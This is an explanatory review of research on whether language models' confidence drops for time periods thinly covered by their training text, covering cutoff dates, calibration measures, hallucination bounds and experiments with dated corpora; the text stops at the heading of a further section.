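# Do language models know which periods their knowledge is thin on?

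## What it means for a model to know where its knowledge is thin

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from the text its developer trained it on, which covers some periods much more fully than others. That text may include many thousands of pages about the 2012 Olympics, but only a handful about a flood three weeks before the developer stopped collecting data, or about a ninth-century kingdom with two surviving chronicles. A model can answer questions about all three in the same fluent prose, so it matters whether its confidence drops for periods that its training text barely covers.

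Whether a model knows which periods its knowledge is thin on involves three quantities: the amount of text about a period, the model's accuracy on questions about it, and the model's confidence in its answers. Scarce text may lead to poor accuracy, and poor accuracy may come with low confidence, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

### How dated facts get into a model

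Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The model picks up facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, a model that must often complete sentences like "The Peace of Westphalia was concluded in" predicts better if its parameters favour 1648, so training moves them towards that date. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) describes models as capturing factual knowledge while learning the probability distribution of text, but adds that they still fail on uncommon facts.

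Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. As is typical, Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant with the values the company wants (Anthropic, 2026).

Some periods have much more text written about them than others. Text about an event accumulates for years, as the first reports are followed by later stories, court rulings, encyclopedia entries, memoirs and passing mentions in texts on other subjects. If a developer stops collecting text in June, the model gets only the first weeks of coverage of a May election. Less text is available about the distant past because fewer people wrote, much of what they wrote has been lost, and a good deal of what survives is in archives that nobody has digitised. Modern historians fill some of the gap, but they tend to write about the same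 wars and rulers.

Temporal density is the amount of training text that covers a given period or states a given dated fact. A period can be anything from a month to several centuries. A period is thin if its density is low relative to the questions people ask about it, so a century covered by a few books is not thin if people only ask who was emperor.

Thin knowledge of the remote past may well affect a model's confidence differently from thin knowledge of the months just before its training data ends. Books on the ninth century often remark that sources are scarce, so a model can learn about the scarcity from the text itself. Articles from the last months before data collection contain no such remark, because their writers didn't know that a model's data would stop there. For recent events, the training data also often contains an older answer that appears more frequently. If thousands of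 documents name the previous minister and a few dozen name the new one, a model may confidently give the outdated name rather than have no answer. These differences don't establish how models behave, but they are a reason not to assume that findings about one period apply to the other.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a date for the end of a model's knowledge, called the reported cutoff. This date may be the training-data cutoff, the latest date of any material in the training set. A single article from January is enough to put the training-data cutoff in January, even if the data contain little else from that winter.

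Some AI developers therefore add a date for reliable knowledge. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page for software developers, defines it as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" and lists it next to the training-data cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reliable date is August 2025 and the training-data cutoff is January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives January 2025 and July 2025. By publishing these gaps, the company in effect acknowledges that the models' knowledge of the last five or six months is thin. Some newer models have no gap. Both dates are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both. It is hard to judge from the dates alone whether the newer data are denser at the end, because the definition doesn't specify how accurate a model's knowledge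 of a month must be to count as reliable.

The reported cutoff can also differ between documents. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for the general public, describes Sonnet 4.6 as "trained on data up until August 2025", which is the model's reliable date in the developer documentation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the help page gives July 2025, which is the training-data cutoff; the reliable date is February. The help page's dates for the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

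All these dates come from the developer, whereas the effective cutoff is found by testing. It is the date at which a model's measured knowledge of a particular subject or source ends, and it can differ from the reported cutoff. One model can have different effective cutoffs for football results and for a software library.

### Four ways to read confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers cannot measure this directly, so they use four substitutes, which do not always give the same result.

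Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But that probability is for a particular wording, so two answers that make the same claim can have very different probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a question about a character who had practised for months for a driving test. The correct option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. Lettered options avoid this problem because the model only has to produce one letter. But somebody has to supply the options, and a question that offers four dates is much easier than one that offers none. Many commercial models also do not expose token probabilities.

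Any model that can follow instructions can be asked to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, but the result depends partly on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence again with prompts of equivalent meaning. The rewording moved scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and pushed between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) identical answers, presented sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's. The percentages averaged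 about 18 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Stated confidence can also fail to reflect information encoded in the model. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their internal activations, while stated confidence lies along a nearly unrelated one.

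A model's confidence can be measured by how often it repeats an answer, without asking it to state a number. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models the same question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. This method misses errors that a model makes every time. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, one model repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and the other repeated two of its eight. One would expect a model to repeat outdated answers about the most recent period in its training data in the same way.

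Finally, abstention is declining to answer. SimpleQA counts it as "not attempted", separately from right and wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) goes further by instructing the model to answer only if it is confident. Abstention is close to what users care about, but it gives a yes or no instead of a degree of confidence, and the threshold depends on the instruction and on post-training. Models also decline for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked for particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals concerned copyright.

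### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a study has a confidence for each answer, by whatever route, and a mark of right or wrong. The model is calibrated if the two match: of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the *N* answers into *B* bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, *n_b*:

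$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, which hides the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so their main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

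Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Halving every confidence would make a good calibration score much worse but leave the AUROC unchanged.

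Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a case where a model was poorly calibrated but could still discriminate to some extent. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least even odds of resolving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it resolved nine, a rate of 0.103. The AUROC was 0.714, so the conjectures it resolved tended to be ones it had rated higher. With only nine successes, the estimate is rough, and proving conjectures is different from recalling facts. Still, a model might similarly be far too confident about a thin period as a whole and have a fair idea of which of its answers are better.

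### Why each period needs its own score

Take a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer. The test has 100 questions about a dense period, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 about a thin period, of which it gets 50 right. All 200 answers fall in one bin. Overall accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 0.70, so:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}}=|0.70-0.70|=0$$

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{dense}}=|0.90-0.70|=0.20,\qquad \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{thin}}=|0.50-0.70|=0.20$$

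The model is 20 points underconfident in the dense period and 20 points overconfident in the thin one. These errors cancel, so its calibration is perfect when the two periods are pooled.

A different pooled score would not help. Suppose a second model also gives 70% confidence throughout but gets 70 questions right in each period, so it is calibrated in both. Without the period labels, both models have the same record of 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, all at 70% confidence. Any score that uses only confidence and correctness must therefore be the same for both.

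| Model | Accuracy (dense / thin) | Confidence (dense / thin) | Pooled ECE | Pooled Brier | Pooled AUROC | ECE by period (dense / thin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even knowledge, flat confidence | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 / 0 |
| Uneven knowledge, flat confidence | 90% / 50% | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Uneven knowledge, confidence that follows the period | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0 / 0 |

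The model whose confidence follows the period behaves as hoped, and its pooled AUROC rises to 0.74. But it gives every answer within a period the same confidence, so its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones in that period. A respectable pooled AUROC can therefore come entirely from telling the periods apart.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with topics instead of periods. Even a score that is perfectly calibrated overall can be systematically too low on US state capitals and too high on citations for theorems in functional analysis. The paper's remedy, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medical questions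 as an example of such a group, and a period would work equally well. Each group needs enough questions to measure its accuracy precisely. With 30 questions about a given month and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 8 points, so an apparent overconfidence of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

### Three abilities

"Knowing where its knowledge is thin" can mean at least three things.

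A model might know where its knowledge ends, in the sense that it can identify the date after which it knows little or nothing. One can test this by asking it for the date, or by asking about events on either side of the date and seeing where it starts declining to answer. A correct date alone is weak evidence of anything more, because a developer can teach the model its published cutoff as a fact, and the model could then recite it without answering questions about the month before any differently.

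A model might know that its knowledge of one period is thinner than its knowledge of another. Its average confidence then falls from the dense period to the thin one, ideally by as much as its accuracy falls. A model with 70% confidence throughout lacks this ability completely.

A model might also know which facts within a period it has learned. For example, it may have learned the date of a famous ninth-century battle but nothing about the losing general. An AUROC computed within the period tests whether its confidence differs between such cases. This ability is probably the most valuable one for users, because a model that lowered its confidence about the whole ninth century would also hedge about the battle.

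A model that predicts its own failures may only be estimating how hard a question is for anybody. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) noted this possibility in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, where they trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a given question correctly. To test it, they compared two models of roughly equal capability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's. For the remote past, obscure topics mostly have little training text, so a model could guess where its knowledge is thin by estimating how obscure a topic is. This doesn't work for recent events, because something like last month's election can be widely known but have little or no coverage in the training text.

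### How well calibrated models are in general

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. When models were trained to predict whether they would answer correctly, their predictions were often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

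Those were mostly models without post-training, and post-training seems to make calibration much worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of their six models on a standard four-option exam. Average ECE, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained models in their usual chat format, while accuracy rose by about five points.

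SimpleQA asked 4,326 short factual questions without answer options. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 38% right. OpenAI's o1-preview also stated confidence levels that were too high, but when it was asked each question 100 times, how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. Whether o1-preview is well calibrated therefore depends on how one measures confidence.

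The best models have since become much more willing to abstain. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues asked 36 models 6,000 specialist questions, without search or supplied documents. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its error rate on the remaining questions was 81%, meaning that it answered 81% of them wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. Its wrong answers covered about half of all the questions. For the late 2026 version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a highest accuracy of 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and a lowest error rate of 4% on questions not answered correctly, for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can get a low error rate on this measure just by declining often, so Gemini 4 Carbon's result may be more informative. It had a rate of 11% and the highest score for right answers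 minus wrong ones.

Results are more mixed when models state their confidence as a number. Of the 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, five had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks one of four options at random and always states 25%. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did far better, and Opus 4.6 was if anything underconfident. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and remembered words but slightly underconfident about questions nobody could answer without having been there. Models from different developers differed just as clearly in a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but were right 97% and 84% of the time, respectively. Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was right 97% of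 the time. The models could see the charts, so these figures concern reading rather than memory.

Models can have very good ECE and AUROC on ordinary trivia. Meyer and colleagues report an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, and 0.048 and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. But both models were right more than 90% of the time, so there are only eight or nine errors per model to learn from.

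Good results of this kind are weak evidence of calibration on thin periods, especially the most recent ones. SimpleQA includes only questions that were answerable by the end of 2023. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 question set, fewer than 2% of the questions relied on information that first became public in 2025. A model could be 50 percentage points overconfident on all of them, and its overall calibration error would change by at most one point.

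## How the amount of text about a period affects what a model learns

Developers rarely release their training data, so researchers rely mainly on a few open corpora to learn how training text is distributed over time. They study the effects of that distribution by training models on text of known date. The evidence linking the amount of text to accuracy is much stronger than the evidence linking it to confidence, which few of the studies measured.

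### How training text is spread over dates

Most web text was published recently, though the events it discusses may be centuries older. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this skew in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*: people put more pages online now than they used to, and they keep updating old ones.

Digitised books peak in a different period. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021) describes a British Library collection of 47,685 English books, mostly from 1800 to 1900, with the number of books rising steeply at the end of the century. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues assembled 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Nearly 98% of it came from Harvard's library, and most of it dates from after 1800. Dolma, an open corpus for training modern models, has about three trillion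 tokens, more than 50 times as many. The figures for the historical collections leave out modern writing about earlier centuries, which adds to the amount of text about those periods.

Although training data leans towards recent publication, it can still be thin on the last months before collection, because later coverage of those months is missing. If an event gets 100 pages in its first month and 10 in each month after that, a developer who stops collecting after one month gets 100 pages, and one who stops after five years gets 690. Kalai and Vempala (2023) similarly note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that most academic papers turn up in several places, such as CVs and publication indexes, but a paper from the last day before data collection may not have done so yet.

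A training corpus can stop covering a type of document well before the model's reported cutoff. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the main pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. From each document they took up to three 14-word passages that no earlier document contained. They found a match for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 onwards. The last match was a statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the model's reported cutoff. Coverage also varied by type of document within the same years. They matched 183 of the 189 short policy statements released up to 2022, but only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes. News stories often quote the statements, so a match may come from a quotation rather than the document itself.

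### Why density is hard to count

Counting mentions of a year gives an incomplete measure of how much text is about that year, because most sentences do not name a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts mentions in OLMo2's training data of every year from 1900 to 2100. It prefers counts of "In" followed by the year to counts of bare four-digit numbers, because many of those numbers are not years. In the news corpus that Dhingra and colleagues used, only 3.9% of sentences mention a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% mention the year the article appeared.

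The remaining sentences can be dated by when their source was published, but publication dates can be badly wrong. Luo and colleagues filtered their corpus by each source's main date, which for a journal can be the year of its first issue. Later volumes of long-running journals got through the filter, and the model, which was meant to contain no information from after 1913, produced answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

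A third approach is to count mentions of people, places and organisations. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed search index of Dolma to count how often each entity in a large subset of Wikidata, a public database of facts, appeared in Dolma under any of its known names. About two-thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

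Many earlier studies used the number of links an entity has in Wikidata to estimate how often it appears in training text. He and colleagues compared the two counts on a logarithmic scale and found a correlation of only 0.29, so one count accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. A study that sorts historical figures by their Wikidata entries may therefore put many of them in the wrong frequency group.

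Even an accurate count of how often a corpus mentions an entity does not measure how many facts it contains about that entity. He and colleagues asked OLMo2-32B about married couples in which one spouse's name was very common in the corpus and the other's was rare. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the common name came first but 45% when the rare name did, although the fact was the same. The gap disappeared when both names were common. The absolute percentages are less reliable, because every statement in the test was true and a model inclined to say yes would score well. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, confirmed 89% of rare town twinnings in a test where OLMo2-32B confirmed 18%.

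Searching for a whole fact can also undercount it, because people can state a fact in many ways and a search for one wording misses the rest, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Improves During Pretraining?*. No available method measures temporal density exactly, so the link between density and accuracy may look weak only because the count is poor.

### Recall follows a curve

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for how recall depends on model size and the amount of text about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Software checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. They multiplied the two results to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

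The main analysis covered 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average quality followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In this formula, *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points.

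Smith and colleagues use an idea called superposition to explain the curve's shape. A model has to store far more facts than it has internal dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. Mentioning a fact more often in the training text strengthens its signal, and larger models have less interference. The model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this account, but other explanations could produce the same curve.

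At the bottom of the curve, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. In the middle, quality rises steadily with the logarithm of both the amount of text and the number of parameters, and models often retrieve a real paper but get some details wrong. At the top, adding text or parameters makes little difference.

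The effect of losing text therefore depends on the starting point. A tenfold fall in *S* lowers the expression in brackets by 0.46, which multiplies the odds, quality divided by (1 − quality), by about 0.63:

| Part of the curve | Starting quality | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Upper ramp | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Middle of the ramp | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
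| Lower ramp | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Floor | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A tenfold drop in the amount of text lowers quality by 0.11 when quality is in the middle of its range, but by only 0.03 when it is near its maximum. That smaller drop still increases the shortfall from a perfect score by about half, from 0.05 to 0.08. When quality is near its minimum, it can't fall much further. By the same formula, a model with about twice as many parameters would make up for a tenfold drop in text. The event in the earlier example had 100 pages instead of 690, which would lower quality from 0.50 to about 0.40.

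If these figures carried over to dates, a model's confidence would need to drop sharply for some thin periods and hardly at all for others. A large model may have been trained on so much text about both the 1990s and the 1890s that it is almost equally accurate on both, even with only a tenth as much text about the 1890s. It would then be right not to lower its confidence for the 1890s.

But these results may not carry over to time periods. Smith and colleagues varied topics, not dates, and had no access to the models' training data. A topic with more papers also has more separate facts to learn, so *S* reflects both the number of facts and how often each is mentioned. The models also chose which references to give, presumably the ones they had learned best, whereas a user asks about a particular fact. And the formula doesn't account for outdated answers that compete with current ones, which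 is a problem mainly for recent events.

The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models seem to recall less-cited papers as well, as one would expect if recall depends on how often training text mentions a paper.

### Facts that appear only once

A separate line of work derives a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in training. It starts from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 statements of fact drawn at random from a large supply, and 200 of them give a fact that comes up only once. Turing's method estimates about a 20% chance that the next statement will give a fact the reader hasn't seen.

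A base model learns to imitate the supply of text, so it should also give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. Some facts follow no rule that a model could learn. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for such arbitrary facts, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result in terms of the missing mass, the total probability of facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass if the possible unseen statements greatly outnumber both the true ones and the documents in the corpus.

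Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to questions and to answers of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. The paper also proves that some calibrated method has an error rate barely above *s*, so the bound is close to the best possible.

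Two periods with the same amount of text can have very different bounds. Suppose the training data has 100 million statements about each of two decades, and each gives the day of the year on which something happened, so *E* is 364. In one decade, most statements repeat well-known facts and only 5% give a fact found nowhere else. In the other, 40% do. For a perfectly calibrated model, with the bound applied to each period separately:

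| Statements about the period | Share seen once | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 3% |
| 100 million | 40% | 38% |
| 1 million | 40% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | No useful minimum |

The theorem guarantees less when there are fewer examples, and it guarantees nothing for a period with 10,000 statements. The last two rows therefore don't mean that a model does better with less text.

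A period can have little text about it and still have only a small share of facts that appear just once in the training data. If only two chronicles survive from a kingdom and every historian repeats the same dozen events from them, nearly every fact about it will appear many times. Recent months may have a larger share of facts that appear once, since many local stories have had only one report, although a major event gets hundreds on its first day. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their data, which can leave a repeated fact with only one appearance.

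The theorem also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. This is doubtful for the last months before data collection, since people will later ask about events that had hardly any coverage at the time. The true error rate for those months could be well above the bound.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on invented biographies, where 15.5% to 99.8% of the facts appeared only once, depending on the dataset. Models trained on datasets with fewer of these facts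 again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster.

In the bigram models, miscalibration grew along with the share of facts seen only once. The theorem applies to models that stay calibrated, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay calibrated when data is thin. Miscalibration here concerns the statements a model generates, not its confidence in answers to questions.

Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by making a model less calibrated. They took a dataset in which 28% of the facts appeared once and, late in training, repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. For one model, T5-Small, false statements fell by about 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote more about those and less about facts it barely knew. For the two GPT-2 models, false statements fell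 by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. The models are tiny by current standards and the biographies follow templates, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### What the bound leaves open

A model may still be able to recognise its likely errors despite the bound. A calibrated model that has never seen a certain person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, so whatever date it produces is almost certainly wrong. But its confidence in that date is equally low, and anyone who can read the token probabilities can see that it is guessing. A model can therefore give many false answers about a period it knows little about and still have appropriately low confidence in them.

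The bound also allows abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it wouldn't produce text in the proportions of its training data. It could still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, with confidence that matches its accuracy.

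A base model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in similar contexts in its training text, and text from just before the cutoff does not particularly encourage that response. Post-training could change this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks favor guessing because they give no credit for abstaining, so a guess always has the better expected score.

The bound also does not explain errors about facts that appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause false statements about these facts. Yet Smith and colleagues find that quality rises gradually over several powers of ten, with no sudden improvement at a second mention. Limited model capacity is a likely reason, and both problems can affect a thin period.

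### Training on text with known dates

Dhingra and colleagues identified three problems with training on text from many years. The first is averaging. If some articles place a basketball player at one club and some at another, a model that ignores dates may have low confidence in both. The second is forgetting, in which a model fails to memorise facts from years with little text. The third is poor temporal calibration. For example, a model should be less sure who will govern Alaska in twenty years than what its capital will be.

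To study these problems, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as who coached a team in a given year. They then trained versions of T5, an early language model, on a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the text without dates, another on the text with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage, and nine more on a single year each.

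The single-year models did best on their own year and worse on years further away, especially later ones. Dhingra and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of text. They widened the training period to 2004–2018 and had the model fill in missing names and dates in news articles. The undated model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100, rose by 6.3 points on articles from 2004 to 2009, the newly added years, and fell by 0.8 points on articles from 2010 to 2018.

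The year prefix improved F1 scores modestly, from 28.1 to 29.6 on TempLAMA questions about 2010–2018 and from 19.8 to 22.2 on questions about 2019 and 2020, which came after the training text. The undated model often gave the most prominent name regardless of the year, for example Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011. None of the models predicted the facts that had changed by 2019 and 2020. The dated model scored higher on those years because it was better at carrying forward facts that hadn't changed.

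The year prefix also affected confidence. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that were correct for 2018 and moved the year in the question forward to 2029. The probability of the old answer fell in all the models, but in the model with the year prefix it fell faster for facts that had already changed. They also wrote 86 questions about the future and measured each model's uncertainty by how widely it spread its probability over a fixed list of cities or countries. In a version of T5 without the news training, uncertainty was the same for every year and every kind of fact. In the news-trained models, it rose as the year advanced, especially for facts that change often, such as the host city of a sports event. With the year prefix, uncertainty about stable facts stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise.

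This is evidence that confidence can depend on the date in a question, but it doesn't show that the models detected thin text. They had no news text from the later years, and they could have learned from earlier years that a team's coach is more likely to change than a landmark's location. A model that had learned this would rightly doubt an old answer about a football coach, but it might be just as sure about a thinly covered event from its last month of data as about a well-covered one, because the facts of a past event don't change. The set of 86 questions is also small, and some questions have more plausible answers than others.

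Su and colleagues looked for differences between years without counting words. They used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 benchmark questions, they measured how surprising each model found the question and its correct answer, as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. Their temporal variability score is the standard deviation across the eight models divided by the mean:

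$$\mathrm{TVS}=\frac{\mathrm{std}_y(\mathrm{NLL}_y)}{\mathrm{mean}_y(\mathrm{NLL}_y)}$$

Su and colleagues found that models learned material better when its coverage varied more from year to year. In 34 of 36 comparisons at the end of training, six other models did better on questions that scored high for this variation. The average difference was 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0, but it fell to 3.7 points after an adjustment for average surprise, and to 1.4 after further controls for difficulty.

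These results do not show that uneven coverage helps. The score measures variation in likelihood, not the amount of text. A question with a low average surprise can also get a high score just because the formula divides by that average. Most importantly, the questions are not about dated events. For example, one asks how to tell when baked goods are done. Each model's year is also the year someone collected its pages, many of which were much older.

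### Models trained only on old text

Luo and colleagues used their historical corpus to train TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and no intended knowledge of anything after 1913. They tested it on events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries. The model had to identify and date each event from a description. The best version gave the right year and some other correct information for 6.2% of 576 events before its cutoff. When the year did not have to be right, it scored 20.3%.

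The same test shows how much recall depends on post-training. Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, scored 2.9% as a base model and 34.5% after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. A low score in a thin period may therefore mean that the model can't express what it has learned. The test also used modern wording, and the researchers kept only events that a current Gemini model could identify. They report no recall scores by decade, so the results don't show whether TypewriterLM does better on the decades with the most text.

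Luo and colleagues also measured surprise, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens in an event description. For the historical models, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff and was higher afterwards. The early rise could be explained by a shortage of text about the last years before the cutoff, but the study doesn't test this. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, surprise was nearly flat across three centuries and slightly lower for recent events. Surprise at a description is not the same as confidence in an answer, and a model can predict a description well without being able to date the event.

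### Comparing corpus counts with memory

The Federal Reserve study by Arunkumar and colleagues makes it possible to compare corpus counts directly with token probabilities. One common test of whether a document was in a model's training data averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of the document's tokens. A high average suggests that it was. For OLMo-2, this score separated policy statements from minutes well (AUROC 0.83). But among documents of the same type and year, it barely separated those with a match in the corpus from those without one (AUROC 0.54).

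The study also tested memory of economic outcomes. Given only a quarter and a year from 2000 to 2024, a model had to judge whether US economic growth was above or below 2%. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.78. But a small model with no training text after 2011 also beat chance, with 0.60 on later quarters. It could not have known those outcomes, so it must have had some general tendency that happened to match them. Six of the seven modern models still did better than a set of small models trained only on text from before each year in question, so they seemed to remember which years had strong growth.

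Documents from different periods differ in style and vocabulary, which is a problem for any test of whether a model's confidence follows the amount of text about a period. These differences can make the model's probabilities vary from one period to another even if the probabilities don't depend on whether a particular document was in its training data.

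## Tests of knowledge in the months before the cutoff

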